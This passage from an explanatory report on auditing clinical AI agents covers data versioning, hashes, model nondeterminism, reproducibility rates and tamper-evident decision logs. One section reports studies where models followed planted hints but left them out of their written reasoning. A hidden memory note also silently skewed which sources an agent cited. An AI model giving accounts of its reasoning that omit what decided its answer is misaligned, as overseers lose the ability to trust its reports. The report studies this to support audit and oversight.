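The auditor can now see that the system held a value of 1.1 at 09:12. Both rows have the same sample time, so the second is a correction, not a new test showing sudden kidney failure. But the table shows only what this database held. If the agent was reading an overnight extract, it may have received the previous day's creatinine or none at all.

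**If the hospital stored a copy of the agent's input,** the auditor can read the text that the model received at 09:12, including "creatinine 1.1 mg/dL". This is the best evidence of what the agent worked from, whichever database supplied it. But the copy doesn't show that the laboratory later changed the result. The auditor has to compare it with the current record to find the change, and needs the versioned table to learn when it happened.

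With both the copy and the versions, the auditor can establish that the dose was right for the information available at 09:12 but wrong given what was available from 10:40. The second injection was not due until the evening, so the review should examine why nobody reconsidered the dose in the hours between.

Under 42 CFR 493.1291(k), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a US laboratory that finds an error in a reported result must promptly notify the person who ordered the test and, if applicable, the individual using the result. It must also issue a corrected report and keep copies of both versions. In practice the message may not arrive. In the analysis that found a correction rate of 0.01%, laboratories had documented the notification in only 58% of cases. The rule also covers notifying people, so if an agent has acted on the result, the hospital has to make sure that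 a correction prompts the agent, or someone supervising it, to review the decision.

Because laboratories have a duty to keep both reports, an auditor may still find the 1.1 there after every copy elsewhere has lost it. Similarly, in Croatia, *Post-analytical laboratory work* recommends preserving evidence of the initial result, and *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics* calls for clear labels on both the withdrawn and the corrected report. Some charts also display the history. According to University of Toledo's *Cancellation-Correction of Resulted Lab Tests* (2023), a result corrected in the hospital's laboratory software automatically appears in the chart with the previous value and the name of the technologist who changed it. A person reading the chart would see this history, but a data warehouse with a single column for the value might drop it.

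### Version numbers and provenance in FHIR

FHIR has a mechanism for retrieving earlier versions. Each entry can carry a version number and the time of its last update, and a server that keeps old versions can return them on request. If the woman's creatinine is entry 8812, the auditor would make two requests:

```
Observation/8812              returns 2.1 (version 2, "corrected")
Observation/8812/_history/1   returns 1.1 (version 1, "final")
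```

The audit is much easier if the agent logs the version number with every read. If the log contains "8812, version 1" and the server now returns version 2, the entry has changed. Version numbers take very little storage, and the log does not need to duplicate the result.

However, FHIR leaves version history optional. A server may number versions without keeping the old ones, or may not track versions at all. Each server publishes a statement of what it supports, so a hospital can check this before it buys or connects an agent. The hospital should also test how its systems record corrections. A laboratory system might mark the first entry as an error and create a new one, and then the history of entry 8812 would not include the value of 2.1.

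Version numbers also help with searches, since repeating a search later is unreliable and FHIR has no general way to search records as they stood at an earlier time, such as 09:12 last Tuesday. The agent's software should log each returned entry's number and version, and also log any search that returned nothing.

Version history does not necessarily explain a change. FHIR has a separate type of entry for that, called Provenance, which can record who made a change, when, why and from which source. In this case it would point to version 2 of the creatinine, name the technologist, and identify version 1 as the entry that version 2 revised. But someone has to program the laboratory system to write the Provenance entry, and the entry need not contain the old value, so it is of limited use once the server has deleted version 1.

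FHIR's Provenance is based on PROV, a general standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV describes the history of data with three kinds of thing: entities, such as a result or a document; activities, such as an analysis; and agents, the people, organisations or software responsible. Standard relations connect them. In the example:

- the repeat analysis generated the result of 2.1;
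- the technologist was responsible for the repeat analysis;
- the result of 2.1 is a revision of the result of 1.1;
- the dosing step used the result of 1.1 and generated the recommendation.

An auditor can follow these links backwards from the recommendation to the faulty result. A hospital can also follow them forwards. If a laboratory finds that an analyser gave false readings all morning, the hospital can look up every recommendation that used one of them and warn the doctors concerned. A version history alone does not allow this, because it does not record who or what read each version.

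PROV supplies the vocabulary but does not make anyone record the events or check that the records are true. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to document how developers build medical language models. The paper specifies five fields to record for each data extraction: the source system, query, time, filters and a hash of the output. Those fields would suit an agent's reads equally well. However, the worked example uses synthetic notes, so it does not show that a busy hospital could keep such records complete.

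### Snapshots and hashes

A snapshot is a copy of a whole database at one moment. It includes things that the history of a single entry leaves out, such as the tables that link codes to their meanings, and it is the most practical protection when a hospital rebuilds its warehouse. But it misses any value that is entered and replaced between snapshots. The creatinine of 1.1 was in the system only from 08:50 to 10:40, so a snapshot taken every midnight would never contain it. A database that saves the old row at each change keeps these values too, but only from the day the hospital turns the feature on.

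A content hash can reveal a change that occurs between two snapshots. If the agent's software hashes the laboratory's response at 09:12 and the auditor hashes today's response the same way, different hashes prove that the responses differ. With a modern hash function, matching hashes make it practically certain that the responses are identical.

The hash cannot restore the 1.1, but it can confirm that a copy from the laboratory's archive matches what the agent read.

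Hashes also give false alarms. A server may return the same result with its fields in a different order or with a new "last updated" time, and either would change the hash. Software therefore has to put the data into a standard form and leave out fields with no clinical meaning before hashing it. Hashing a bare number also creates a privacy problem. Creatinine has only a few hundred plausible values, so anyone who obtained the hash could try them all until one matched. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

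For most hospitals, the sensible choice is to store the text the agent received, along with the version numbers of the entries it came from. The text for one decision takes up little space compared with a medical image. The main drawback is that the hospital has another collection of patient data to protect.

### Guidelines, drug databases and search indexes

An agent also uses sources other than the patient record, and those change too. In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology's guideline on atrial fibrillation dropped sex from the stroke score. A 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure scores 4 under the older version and 3 under the newer one. Both scores are correct for their version, so an auditor who finds a 4 in the record needs to know which version the agent used.

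Like blood results, guidelines have two relevant times. A hospital's new dosing protocol might take effect on 1 March but reach the agent's document library on 9 March. If the agent followed the old protocol on 5 March, it used the latest edition it had, and the fault lies with whoever was responsible for updating the library. The auditor can establish this only if the library records both dates.

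Journals also retract papers. *The Lancet* published a large study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on 22 May 2020 and retracted it on 4 June. Software that searched the literature between those dates could have found the paper with no warning attached. A later audit has to distinguish that case from one where the software cited a paper after its retraction.

Drug databases are harder to check because their suppliers typically send regular updates that replace the previous files. An interaction rated moderate in March may be rated severe in April. The hospital can keep each release, if its licence allows, or log the release number and the full answer the agent received. The release number alone is enough only if the supplier can still produce that release years later.

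A search index can change even when the documents in it don't. Software that lets an agent search by meaning usually cuts documents into passages, uses an AI model to convert each passage into a list of numbers, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. If the supplier cuts the documents differently or replaces the model, the same question can bring up different passages. A paragraph on kidney function might drop from third to twelfth in the results, and an agent that reads only the top five would then miss it.

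A file list with version numbers would not reveal this. The agent's software has to log the passages that the search returned, in order, with the edition of each document and an identifier for that build of the index. The stored passages show what the agent read, but to investigate why the search left out a more relevant paragraph, the auditor would also need the old index itself and the model that built it.

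## Can the AI's reasoning be reproduced?

A hospital can replay an AI agent's actions if its systems recorded them. But rerunning the model on the same input may produce a different output, sometimes different enough to change a patient's treatment. Even a convincing explanation from the model may leave out what determined its recommendation.

### Replaying the events

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a research tool whose logs show how complete records need to be for a replay. Each time the agent calls the model, TRACE saves the full context, including the instructions, the results of earlier tool calls and any notes the agent keeps about the user. It also saves the exact request sent to the model's supplier, every tool call and every change to a file.

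An auditor can easily overlook the notes an agent keeps about its user. Hagar tested TRACE on elections, not healthcare. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterms, with a fixed set of ten search results for each question. Adding one sentence to the agent's memory, saying that the user liked to read a certain publisher, raised the share of answers that cited this publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A reader of the answer would not have known the sentence existed. A clinical agent might keep similar notes about a doctor's preferences, and an auditor who replayed a decision without them could miss the reason for it.

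### Why identical input can give different output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, usually partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text, but in practice they often don't.

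The trouble starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. With three significant digits:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

In the first line, rounding wipes out each 0.4 separately. In the second, the two small numbers add up to enough to survive it.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, even with random sampling turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes this mainly to the way servers batch requests. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size. The numbers behind one patient's recommendation therefore depend very slightly on how busy the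 server is. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their order. Each token affects those that follow, so the rest of the text can then differ too. Engineers had often blamed the processor's many parallel parts, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the model's calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

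The difference in the first test was harmless because Queens is in New York City, but in a clinical recommendation the two nearly tied options might be different doses. The fix slows the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 without it.

### Reruns on commercial models

A hospital can apply this fix only to a model it runs itself. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested models offered as commercial services. The study covered 14 deployments: seven models, each reached by two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud platform. Each deployment received 70 prompts five times a day on two days. The models judged whether public documents about blood glucose meters met points in US guidance. This task involved no patient data, but each output had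 a label, a reason and quoted evidence, much as a clinical recommendation might.

In 12 of the 14 deployments, the label for at least one prompt changed. The table gives some of the first day's results as the number of prompts, out of 70, on which the five runs differed.

| Model and route | Label | Passages cited | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
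| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |

One prompt asked whether a manufacturer had tested at least two meters, with at least ten measurements for each. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. More often, the answer stayed the same but the evidence cited for it changed. An auditor who reran a decision and compared only the recommendations would miss the change in evidence.

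Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one of the seven models that ran at temperature 0, which switches off random sampling. The OpenAI models and the newer Claude models rejected the setting, and Google's models ignored it. A hospital that uses any of these six models can therefore expect reruns to vary.

On Suzuki's own server, which used a fix of the same kind, Gemma gave identical outputs throughout. With the fix off and eight senders submitting prompts at once, its full output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and its label on five. Running with the fix took 18% longer. Even with the fix, exact repetition depended on the hardware. In a larger test, moving the whole system to another type of processor changed 34 of 776 labels. A hospital that wants exact reruns would have to log the processor type and server settings along with the model, and keep that type of processor available.

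Suzuki's employer sells the repeatable system in this comparison, and nobody outside the company had reproduced its results. The variation in the commercial models is easier to accept because it fits what Thinking Machines found and anyone with an account can check it.

### When the supplier changes or retires the model

Most suppliers let customers request a model by a general name, which may point to a newer version from one month to the next, or by the name of a specific version, which is called version pinning. Without pinning, an auditor may rerun a different version from the one that made the recommendation. But a hospital that pins a version doesn't get the supplier's improvements until it has tested and adopted a newer one.

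Pinning a model's name doesn't guarantee that its behaviour stays the same. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day, but one or two prompts got a different label on the second day, although the model's name had not changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more consistent through one route than the other. Suzuki could not tell why from the outside. Unless outputs repeat exactly, a customer can detect an unannounced change only statistically, for instance by sending the same test cases every week and checking whether the mix of answers shifts.

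Like LeakBench, TRACE logs both the model requested and the model that the supplier reported using. If an agent requested a general name and the supplier reported a dated version, the log shows which version the name referred to that day. As a further precaution, Hagar suggests mixing the runs of different experimental conditions in random order. An auditor comparing reruns with and without a certain test result should do the same. Otherwise, if the supplier updated the model halfway through, the auditor might mistake the effect of the update for the effect of the test result.

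A hospital cannot rerun a hosted model version after the supplier retires it. Suzuki notes that suppliers retire these versions on months' notice, whereas EU law requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation on medical devices for at least ten years. A hospital that receives a complaint three years after a decision will probably have to rely on a replay. It can prepare by doing reruns as soon as staff report a serious incident and storing the results. Alternatively, it can use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and archive those files with the software that runs them.

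### Reproducibility as a rate

Because outputs vary, an auditor should ask how often a rerun gives the same recommendation. Suppose an auditor reruns the anticoagulant decision 100 times on the stored input. In 90 runs the agent recommends starting the drug, and in ten it recommends repeating the kidney test first. The chance that any two runs agree is:

```
0.9 x 0.9 + 0.1 x 0.1 = 0.82
```

If a model makes one recommendation 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, a single rerun would differ from the original about 18% of the time, even if nothing had changed. With 100 reruns, the auditor can tell whether the original recommendation was the usual one or the unusual one.

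A few matching reruns are weak evidence that an agent's answer is reproducible. If the agent gave a different answer 45% of the time, five reruns would still all match the original about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, an auditor needs 59 matching reruns in a row to be 95% confident that the agent gives a different answer less than 5% of the time.

Agents also have more chances to diverge between runs than a model answering one question. If each of 27 tool calls, the average in PhysicianBench, independently had a 99% chance of coming out the same, the whole sequence would repeat only 76% of the time. A fair rerun must also give the agent the stored responses to its queries, which TRACE can do with tools that return fixed results.

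In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on clinical agents. They gave two small open models 50 tasks in a test EHR, such as ordering a test or a referral, ran each task five times on identical input, and compared the orders. With Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the same task produced different orders 78% of the time, averaged across the tasks where the agent ordered anything. Close to temperature 0, the figure was 33%. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 29% and 8%.

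Some of these differences were technical, such as an order sent to an address that the server would have rejected, but others would matter to a patient. At the higher temperature, Llama ordered something in 43 of the tasks. In 26 of these it placed an order in some runs and none in others, and in 28 it changed the clinical content, such as the test, a recorded value or the dose. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing verdict, so the differences did not show in its score. These models were weak and failed most tasks, and the researchers found no task in which an agent passed every run but changed what it ordered. The experiment shows that identical input can lead to different orders, but its rates do not apply to the much stronger models now on sale.

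Stronger models seem to score more consistently from run to run. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on tasks that involve searching for clinical evidence. Agreement between the runs' scores was 0.865 in one set of results and 0.890 in another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But two runs can earn the same score with different answers.

Studies of text often report similarity of meaning instead. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) put 15 questions about bird flu to each model 30 times. Average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports values of 0.94 to 0.97 for models that reworded their answers almost every time. These scores suit general information better than treatment decisions. "Give 60 mg once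 a day" and "give 60 mg twice a day" are very similar sentences, but the second doubles the daily dose, so an auditor should compare the drug, dose and timing directly.

Suzuki notes that a 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration lists reproducibility across repeated runs among the properties to evaluate in generative AI devices.

### Whether the written reasoning shows what produced the answer

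Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Nobody can check this just by reading the text, so researchers change the input in a known way and see whether the text mentions the change.

Anthropic ran a well-known test of this kind in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the design:

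1. The researchers took multiple-choice questions and recorded the model's answers.
2. They asked the same questions with a planted hint. There were six kinds, including an answer suggested by the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata.
3. They selected the cases in which the hint had changed the answer.
4. They counted how often the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted it were longer than those that included it, so length and detail don't indicate faithfulness.

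Young later applied the same kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, with results from 39.7% to 89.9%. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with only 28.6% of the final answers. A hospital should therefore store the reasoning text as well as the answer whenever the supplier provides it. The percentages are approximate because they depend on how acknowledgement is classified. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

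Medical questions give similar results. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half the cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The nearest equivalent in a hospital would be a referral letter that already names a diagnosis. An agent might adopt the diagnosis and then justify it from the symptoms, and a reviewer who read only the justification would think the agent had reached it independently.

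Another kind of test removes something the explanation relies on. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out each reasoning step in the question, one at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 exam questions. Removing a clinical factor that a model had cited for its answer changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

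These low figures do not prove that the other steps and factors were irrelevant. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so a model that used all of them might still reach that answer with one missing. Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed the answer more often on harder questions, which fits this explanation because harder questions may have fewer spare clues. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cautions, conversely, that a changed answer does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

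Bolla and colleagues also asked each question ten times. Depending on the model, 73% to 96% of the runs gave the same answer, but the lists of key factors from any two runs had only 3% to 14% of their entries in common. Different names for the same factor may explain part of the low overlap, but repeated answers are still poor evidence that the reasoning was the same each time.

Some researchers think the hint tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It may leave out one influence and still describe the others truthfully, just as a doctor's note does not list everything the doctor noticed. This is a fair objection to calling an incomplete chain of thought false, but it is less helpful to an auditor, who may be looking for the influence that was left out.

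Auditors sometimes have little written reasoning to examine. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

An auditor should therefore treat written reasoning as a list of claims to test. If the agent wrote that it recommended the anticoagulant because the kidney result was normal, the auditor can remove that result and rerun the case 100 times. If the share of runs recommending the drug falls from 90% to 40%, the result clearly mattered, even if nobody can say how the model weighed it. If the share stays at 90%, the stated reason is doubtful, unless something else in the record also showed normal kidney function.

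### Human clinicians can't reproduce their reasoning either

It would be unfair to reject an AI agent merely because nobody can fully reconstruct why it made a recommendation, since the same is true of doctors. A doctor asked to explain a decision a year later will usually reread the chart and infer what they must have been thinking. By then they know how the patient fared, and may sincerely misremember how worried they were. Nor can anyone recreate the original situation to test whether the doctor would decide the same way again.

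But a hospital has more to rely on than a doctor's memory. The doctor can answer follow-up questions, can lose their licence and can change how they practise. Colleagues know roughly how a trained doctor thinks, so they can often tell when an explanation does not make sense. A model's fluent explanation deserves less trust, because the hint experiments show that it can easily omit what decided the answer.

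A good log partly makes up for this. It is written at the time of the decision, so knowledge of the outcome cannot influence it. It can contain the exact text the model received, in order and with timestamps, including a result that a doctor would have forgotten or never noticed. Unlike with a doctor, the hospital can also rerun the case a hundred times, with or without the kidney result, as long as the same model remains available.

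Such tests are also more important for software, because a model's blind spot may affect patients at every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's affects only that doctor's own patients. If the agent makes a dangerous recommendation in three of 100 reruns, the same rate across 10,000 similar patients would mean about 300 dangerous recommendations, even though the auditor could dismiss the original as a rare accident.

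## What should the record of one AI decision contain, and how is it protected?

A decision record should let an auditor answer all six audit questions without running the model again, because the model may no longer exist and a rerun may give a different result. No single organisation holds all the evidence needed. Well-known techniques can reveal later tampering, but keeping the patient data in the record private is harder.

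### The fields of a decision record

The table uses the enoxaparin case, in which an agent read a creatinine of 1.1 that the laboratory later corrected. The last column shows who usually holds each field, though contracts vary.

| Field | In the example | Audit question | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and requester | The doctor's request, the agent's login and its permissions | Under whose authority? | Hospital |
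| Input text | Everything the model received, including its instructions and any saved notes | What did the agent read? | AI vendor |
| Data versions | Creatinine entry 8812, version 1 | In which version? | AI vendor for the number, EHR vendor for the old version |
| Reference sources | The edition of the dosing guideline and the passages retrieved | In which version? | AI vendor |
| Model | The name requested, the version reported and the settings | By which model? | AI vendor and model developer |
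| Steps | Each query, calculation and error, in order | By what steps? | AI vendor, with the EHR's access log as a check |
| Written reasoning | The model's text before its answer | By what steps? | Model developer, which may not release all of it |
| Output | "60 mg twice a day", as the doctor saw it | What did a person then do? | AI vendor and hospital |
| Human response | Approval at 09:15, with the doctor's name and any reason | What did a person then do? | Hospital |
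| Action and outcome | The order, the injections given and the bleed | What did a person then do? | Hospital |

The AI vendor initially holds most of the evidence about the agent's own work. If the hospital leaves it there, the evidence could be lost when the vendor deletes its records or goes out of business, so the hospital should have a copy delivered soon after each decision. It should also check that the vendor captures the input text at all. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a widely used open standard for software logs, the event that holds a model's inputs and outputs is opt-in, so a vendor may never have switched it on.

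*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format called MedLog. It has nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved documents and reasoning, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. Each call to a model gets its own record, and a shared run number can link the calls from one agent's task. The software sends the first part of the record when the call starts, so there is a record even if the call fails.

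The researchers tried MedLog at four sites in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States and collected about 3.1 million records. More than 90% came from a model that predicts missed appointments, and none of the four systems recommended treatment. In an intensive care unit in Bern, they studied a model that warns of circulatory failure. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average risk score fell from 0.18 when the latest laboratory measurement was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have taken the falling score as a sign of improvement. The researchers found the problem because they could compare each score with the age of the data behind it.

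MedLog's field for internal artifacts is optional, and a hospital may fill it for only a sample of calls to the model. Sampling works well for monitoring a model across thousands of patients, but an auditor investigating one patient's injury needs the record of that decision, which the sample may not include.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let users edit or delete old ones. An administrator with enough access may be able to bypass this restriction, so many designs add a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

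```
   time   event                                previous   hash
1  09:12  agent read creatinine 1.1            0000       7c1e
2  09:12  agent recommended 60 mg twice a day  7c1e       b940
3  09:15  doctor approved                      b940       2fd8
```

The software calculates each hash from the whole entry, including the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes the 1.1 in entry 1 to 2.1, that entry's hash changes too, say to e35a. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so the two no longer match. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate the hashes of all three entries.

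Someone who controls the whole log can do that. They can also delete entry 3, which makes it look as if no doctor approved the dose, and the two remaining entries still form a valid chain. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) reports a small test in which a chain of four records exposed a change to the first record. The paper notes that the chain could not reveal entries missing from the end without an external anchor.

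An anchor is a copy of the latest hash, kept by someone outside the control of the people who run the log. If the hospital sends 2fd8 to an outside body at 09:20, nobody can later remove or rewrite the three entries without creating a mismatch. Entries written since the last anchor can still be changed without detection, so the hospital has to decide how often to send one. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and logging agents' actions, an outside service time-stamps a combined hash for each batch of entries. If an officially approved European trust service did this, EU law would presume that the time-stamped hashes had not been altered.

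A hash chain can reveal whether logged entries were later changed or removed, but not whether they were true or complete when the software wrote them. If the agent received a creatinine of 2.1 but its software logged 1.1, the chain would preserve the wrong number. If the software never logged a second query, the chain would show no gap. *Mandato* describes its log as letting an auditor verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can only mean that no logged entry has disappeared. To find events that the software never logged, the auditor has to compare the chain with an independent source, such as the EHR's access log.

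### ClinGuard

A group at Duke University published *ClinGuard* in 2026. It is the most detailed design for a clinical decision record so far, and it also checks each proposed action before anything happens. Its worked example is arranging a patient's move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility:

1. A discharge order starts the process. ClinGuard takes a frozen snapshot of the relevant patient data and hashes it.
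2. A language model proposes an action, such as sending a referral packet to a facility, and has to give a source for every claim.
3. A separate program, the sentinel, checks the proposal with fixed rules. In order, it checks permissions and privacy, sources, hospital and insurer policy, completeness, and who is responsible for signing off. It stops at the first failure.
4. The sentinel approves the proposal, returns it for revision, or blocks it and passes it to a person.
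5. An approved action goes ahead through a connection that has only the permissions it needs.
6. ClinGuard writes a decision record and adds a short entry to a hash-chained ledger.

In the sample record, the model proposes sending the packet without a screening form that some patients need before admission to a nursing facility. The record includes the policy that the proposal violated, the policy's version number, and the sentinel's instruction to obtain the form. It also lists two facilities that the system rejected. One was close to the patient's family, but nobody had verified that it could provide the care needed. The other could give intravenous antibiotics but was outside the insurer's network. Reasons like these are more useful than a fluent explanation because an auditor can check them against other records.

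The ledger entry contains hashes of the patient data, the proposal, the sentinel's verdict and the resulting action. It also identifies the exact sentinel build that gave the verdict, so an auditor can rerun the check with the same software. To guard against someone replacing the whole chain, ClinGuard requires write-once storage, a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff and regular publication of the latest hash to an outside witness.

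The sample record stores pointers to the patient data, and one of these is a search for the patient's most recent creatinine. If the laboratory later corrected the result, the same search would return the new value, so the hospital would also have to keep the frozen snapshot to reconstruct the decision.

The developers tested ClinGuard on retrospective and synthetic data, with GPT-5.4 mini making the proposals. With up to 32 simulated users, the checks and logging took a median of about 0.1 seconds in a process that lasted around 25 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. Verifying a chain of 100,000 ledger entries took 0.66 seconds.

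They also took 300 proposals, 200 based on synthetic patients and 100 on real hospital records, and introduced five kinds of fault into each. A fault counted as caught only if the right check was set off by the altered proposal and not by the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% in the hospital set. It caught four of the five kinds, including invented policy numbers and out-of-date patient data, at least 99% of the time. It caught missing documents only 56.5% of the time in the synthetic set and 37% in the hospital set, mainly because many of the originals already lacked the required form and had set off the same check.

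These rates show that the checks work as designed, but not how many real mistakes ClinGuard would catch, because the developers derived the faults from the rules that the sentinel enforces. None of the 674 proposals in the main load test reached approval, partly because the data lacked screening forms and insurance records. The test therefore doesn't show how often ClinGuard would delay a sound proposal when the paperwork is complete. The test also did not involve live care or a connection that could write to a commercial EHR.

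The developers also did not ask an independent auditor to reconstruct an incident from the records, which is what the records are for. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a general logging system for agents, did include investigation drills, but the experimenters chose the questions and simulated the failures. Duke plans a trial in which hospital units adopt ClinGuard at randomly chosen times. At first, it will only draft actions. Later, staff will have to approve any action that reaches outside the hospital. Three of ClinGuard's five authors are inventors on a pending patent that covers the design.

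ClinGuard authorises nothing if it cannot write to its ledger. This prevents unlogged actions, but a fault in the logging system would also stop the work, so a hospital needs a manual fallback.

Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, propose a graph instead of a separate record for each action. Their Action Provenance Graph links prompts, plans, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and outcomes, with a digital signature on each tool call and decision. If someone questioned a diagnosis, a compliance officer could follow the links back to the records the agent had used. This would suit an agent whose early conclusion affects several later steps. However, a link from reasoning to a diagnosis may show only what the agent reported about itself, and a signature does not make that report accurate. The paper includes a plan for testing the framework but no results.

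### The model's own history

A decision record identifies the model but does not describe how its developer built it. If an agent repeatedly misjudged kidney function in older women, an auditor would want to know whether its training data included enough of them. Developers can document the training data in a datasheet, which covers its sources, contents and labels, and the model in a model card, which covers its purpose, test results and limits.

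Imanov and colleagues adapt both for clinical text. Their datasheet covers how the developer removed identifying details, what risk remains, how often the people labelling the notes agreed, and whether near-copies of training notes appear in the test data. So far they have filled it in only for 498,000 synthetic notes.

People usually write datasheets and model cards by hand after the work is finished. *AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes software that collects much of the information during development. It logs the version of each dataset and script, the training settings, the software used and the test results. Developers still have to enter the model's purpose and risks themselves. The passport can also include the experience of the radiologist who outlined a tumour, since this may affect the quality of the training data.

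Kalokyri and colleagues used the software while developing a model that outlines suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans, with data from a project covering more than 14,300 patients. The software does not yet monitor models in use or support training spread across several hospitals. They describe it as open source, but when they published, only project members could access the code. The passport identifies files by MD5 checksums, an old kind of hash. Someone can construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum, so the checksums are better at catching mix-ups than fraud.

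*Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Product Passport, which also covers the purpose of the original study and the system on which the model runs. The passport logs every change to the documentation and who made it. Its developers consulted 21 people, including clinicians and patients, at a workshop in Lisbon, and produced a sample passport for a model that predicts death within a year in people with heart failure.

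The model was still being validated, but its passport is an example of how such a document could help an audit. According to the passport, the model sometimes overestimates the risk of low-risk patients when a measurement of the heart's pumping is missing. An auditor who found a surprisingly high score could check the decision record to see whether that measurement was missing.

Both passports suit models that a hospital or research group builds itself. If an agent runs on a commercial language model, the hospital can record only what the developer discloses about the model's training, but it can still document its own choices. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* provides open-source software that links a model's versions and test results to approvals and waivers, so an auditor could find out who allowed a particular version into use.

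### Storing the text or only pointers

A hospital can store the full text the model received, or only pointers to the source data. Pointers take up less space and don't duplicate patient data, but they are useful only as long as the source system keeps the version the model received.

Storage is rarely a good reason to avoid keeping text. Suppose each decision involves 120 kB of text, about 30,000 tokens, and the hospital's agents make 10,000 decisions a day:

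```
120 kB x 10,000 decisions = 1.2 GB a day
1.2 GB x 365 days         = 438 GB a year
```

An ordinary laptop could hold a year of that. The assumed size is fairly generous, since ClinGuard's tests used an average of about 18,000 tokens per transaction. If the software saved the whole context again at each of 27 model calls, and the context averaged 60 kB, one decision would take up 1.6 MB and a year's decisions about 6 TB. Saving each new piece of text only once avoids most of that growth. Scans and genomes are much larger, and for those Noori and colleagues recommend storing a stable identifier that an auditor can use to retrieve the data.

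### The log as a second copy of the patient record

Privacy is a stronger reason to store less. A log with the full input text soon contains much of the patient record, and often information that isn't in the record. A doctor might tell the agent about suspected domestic violence that they deliberately left out of the chart. The log also shows how each doctor responds to the agent's advice, which a hospital could use to monitor its staff.

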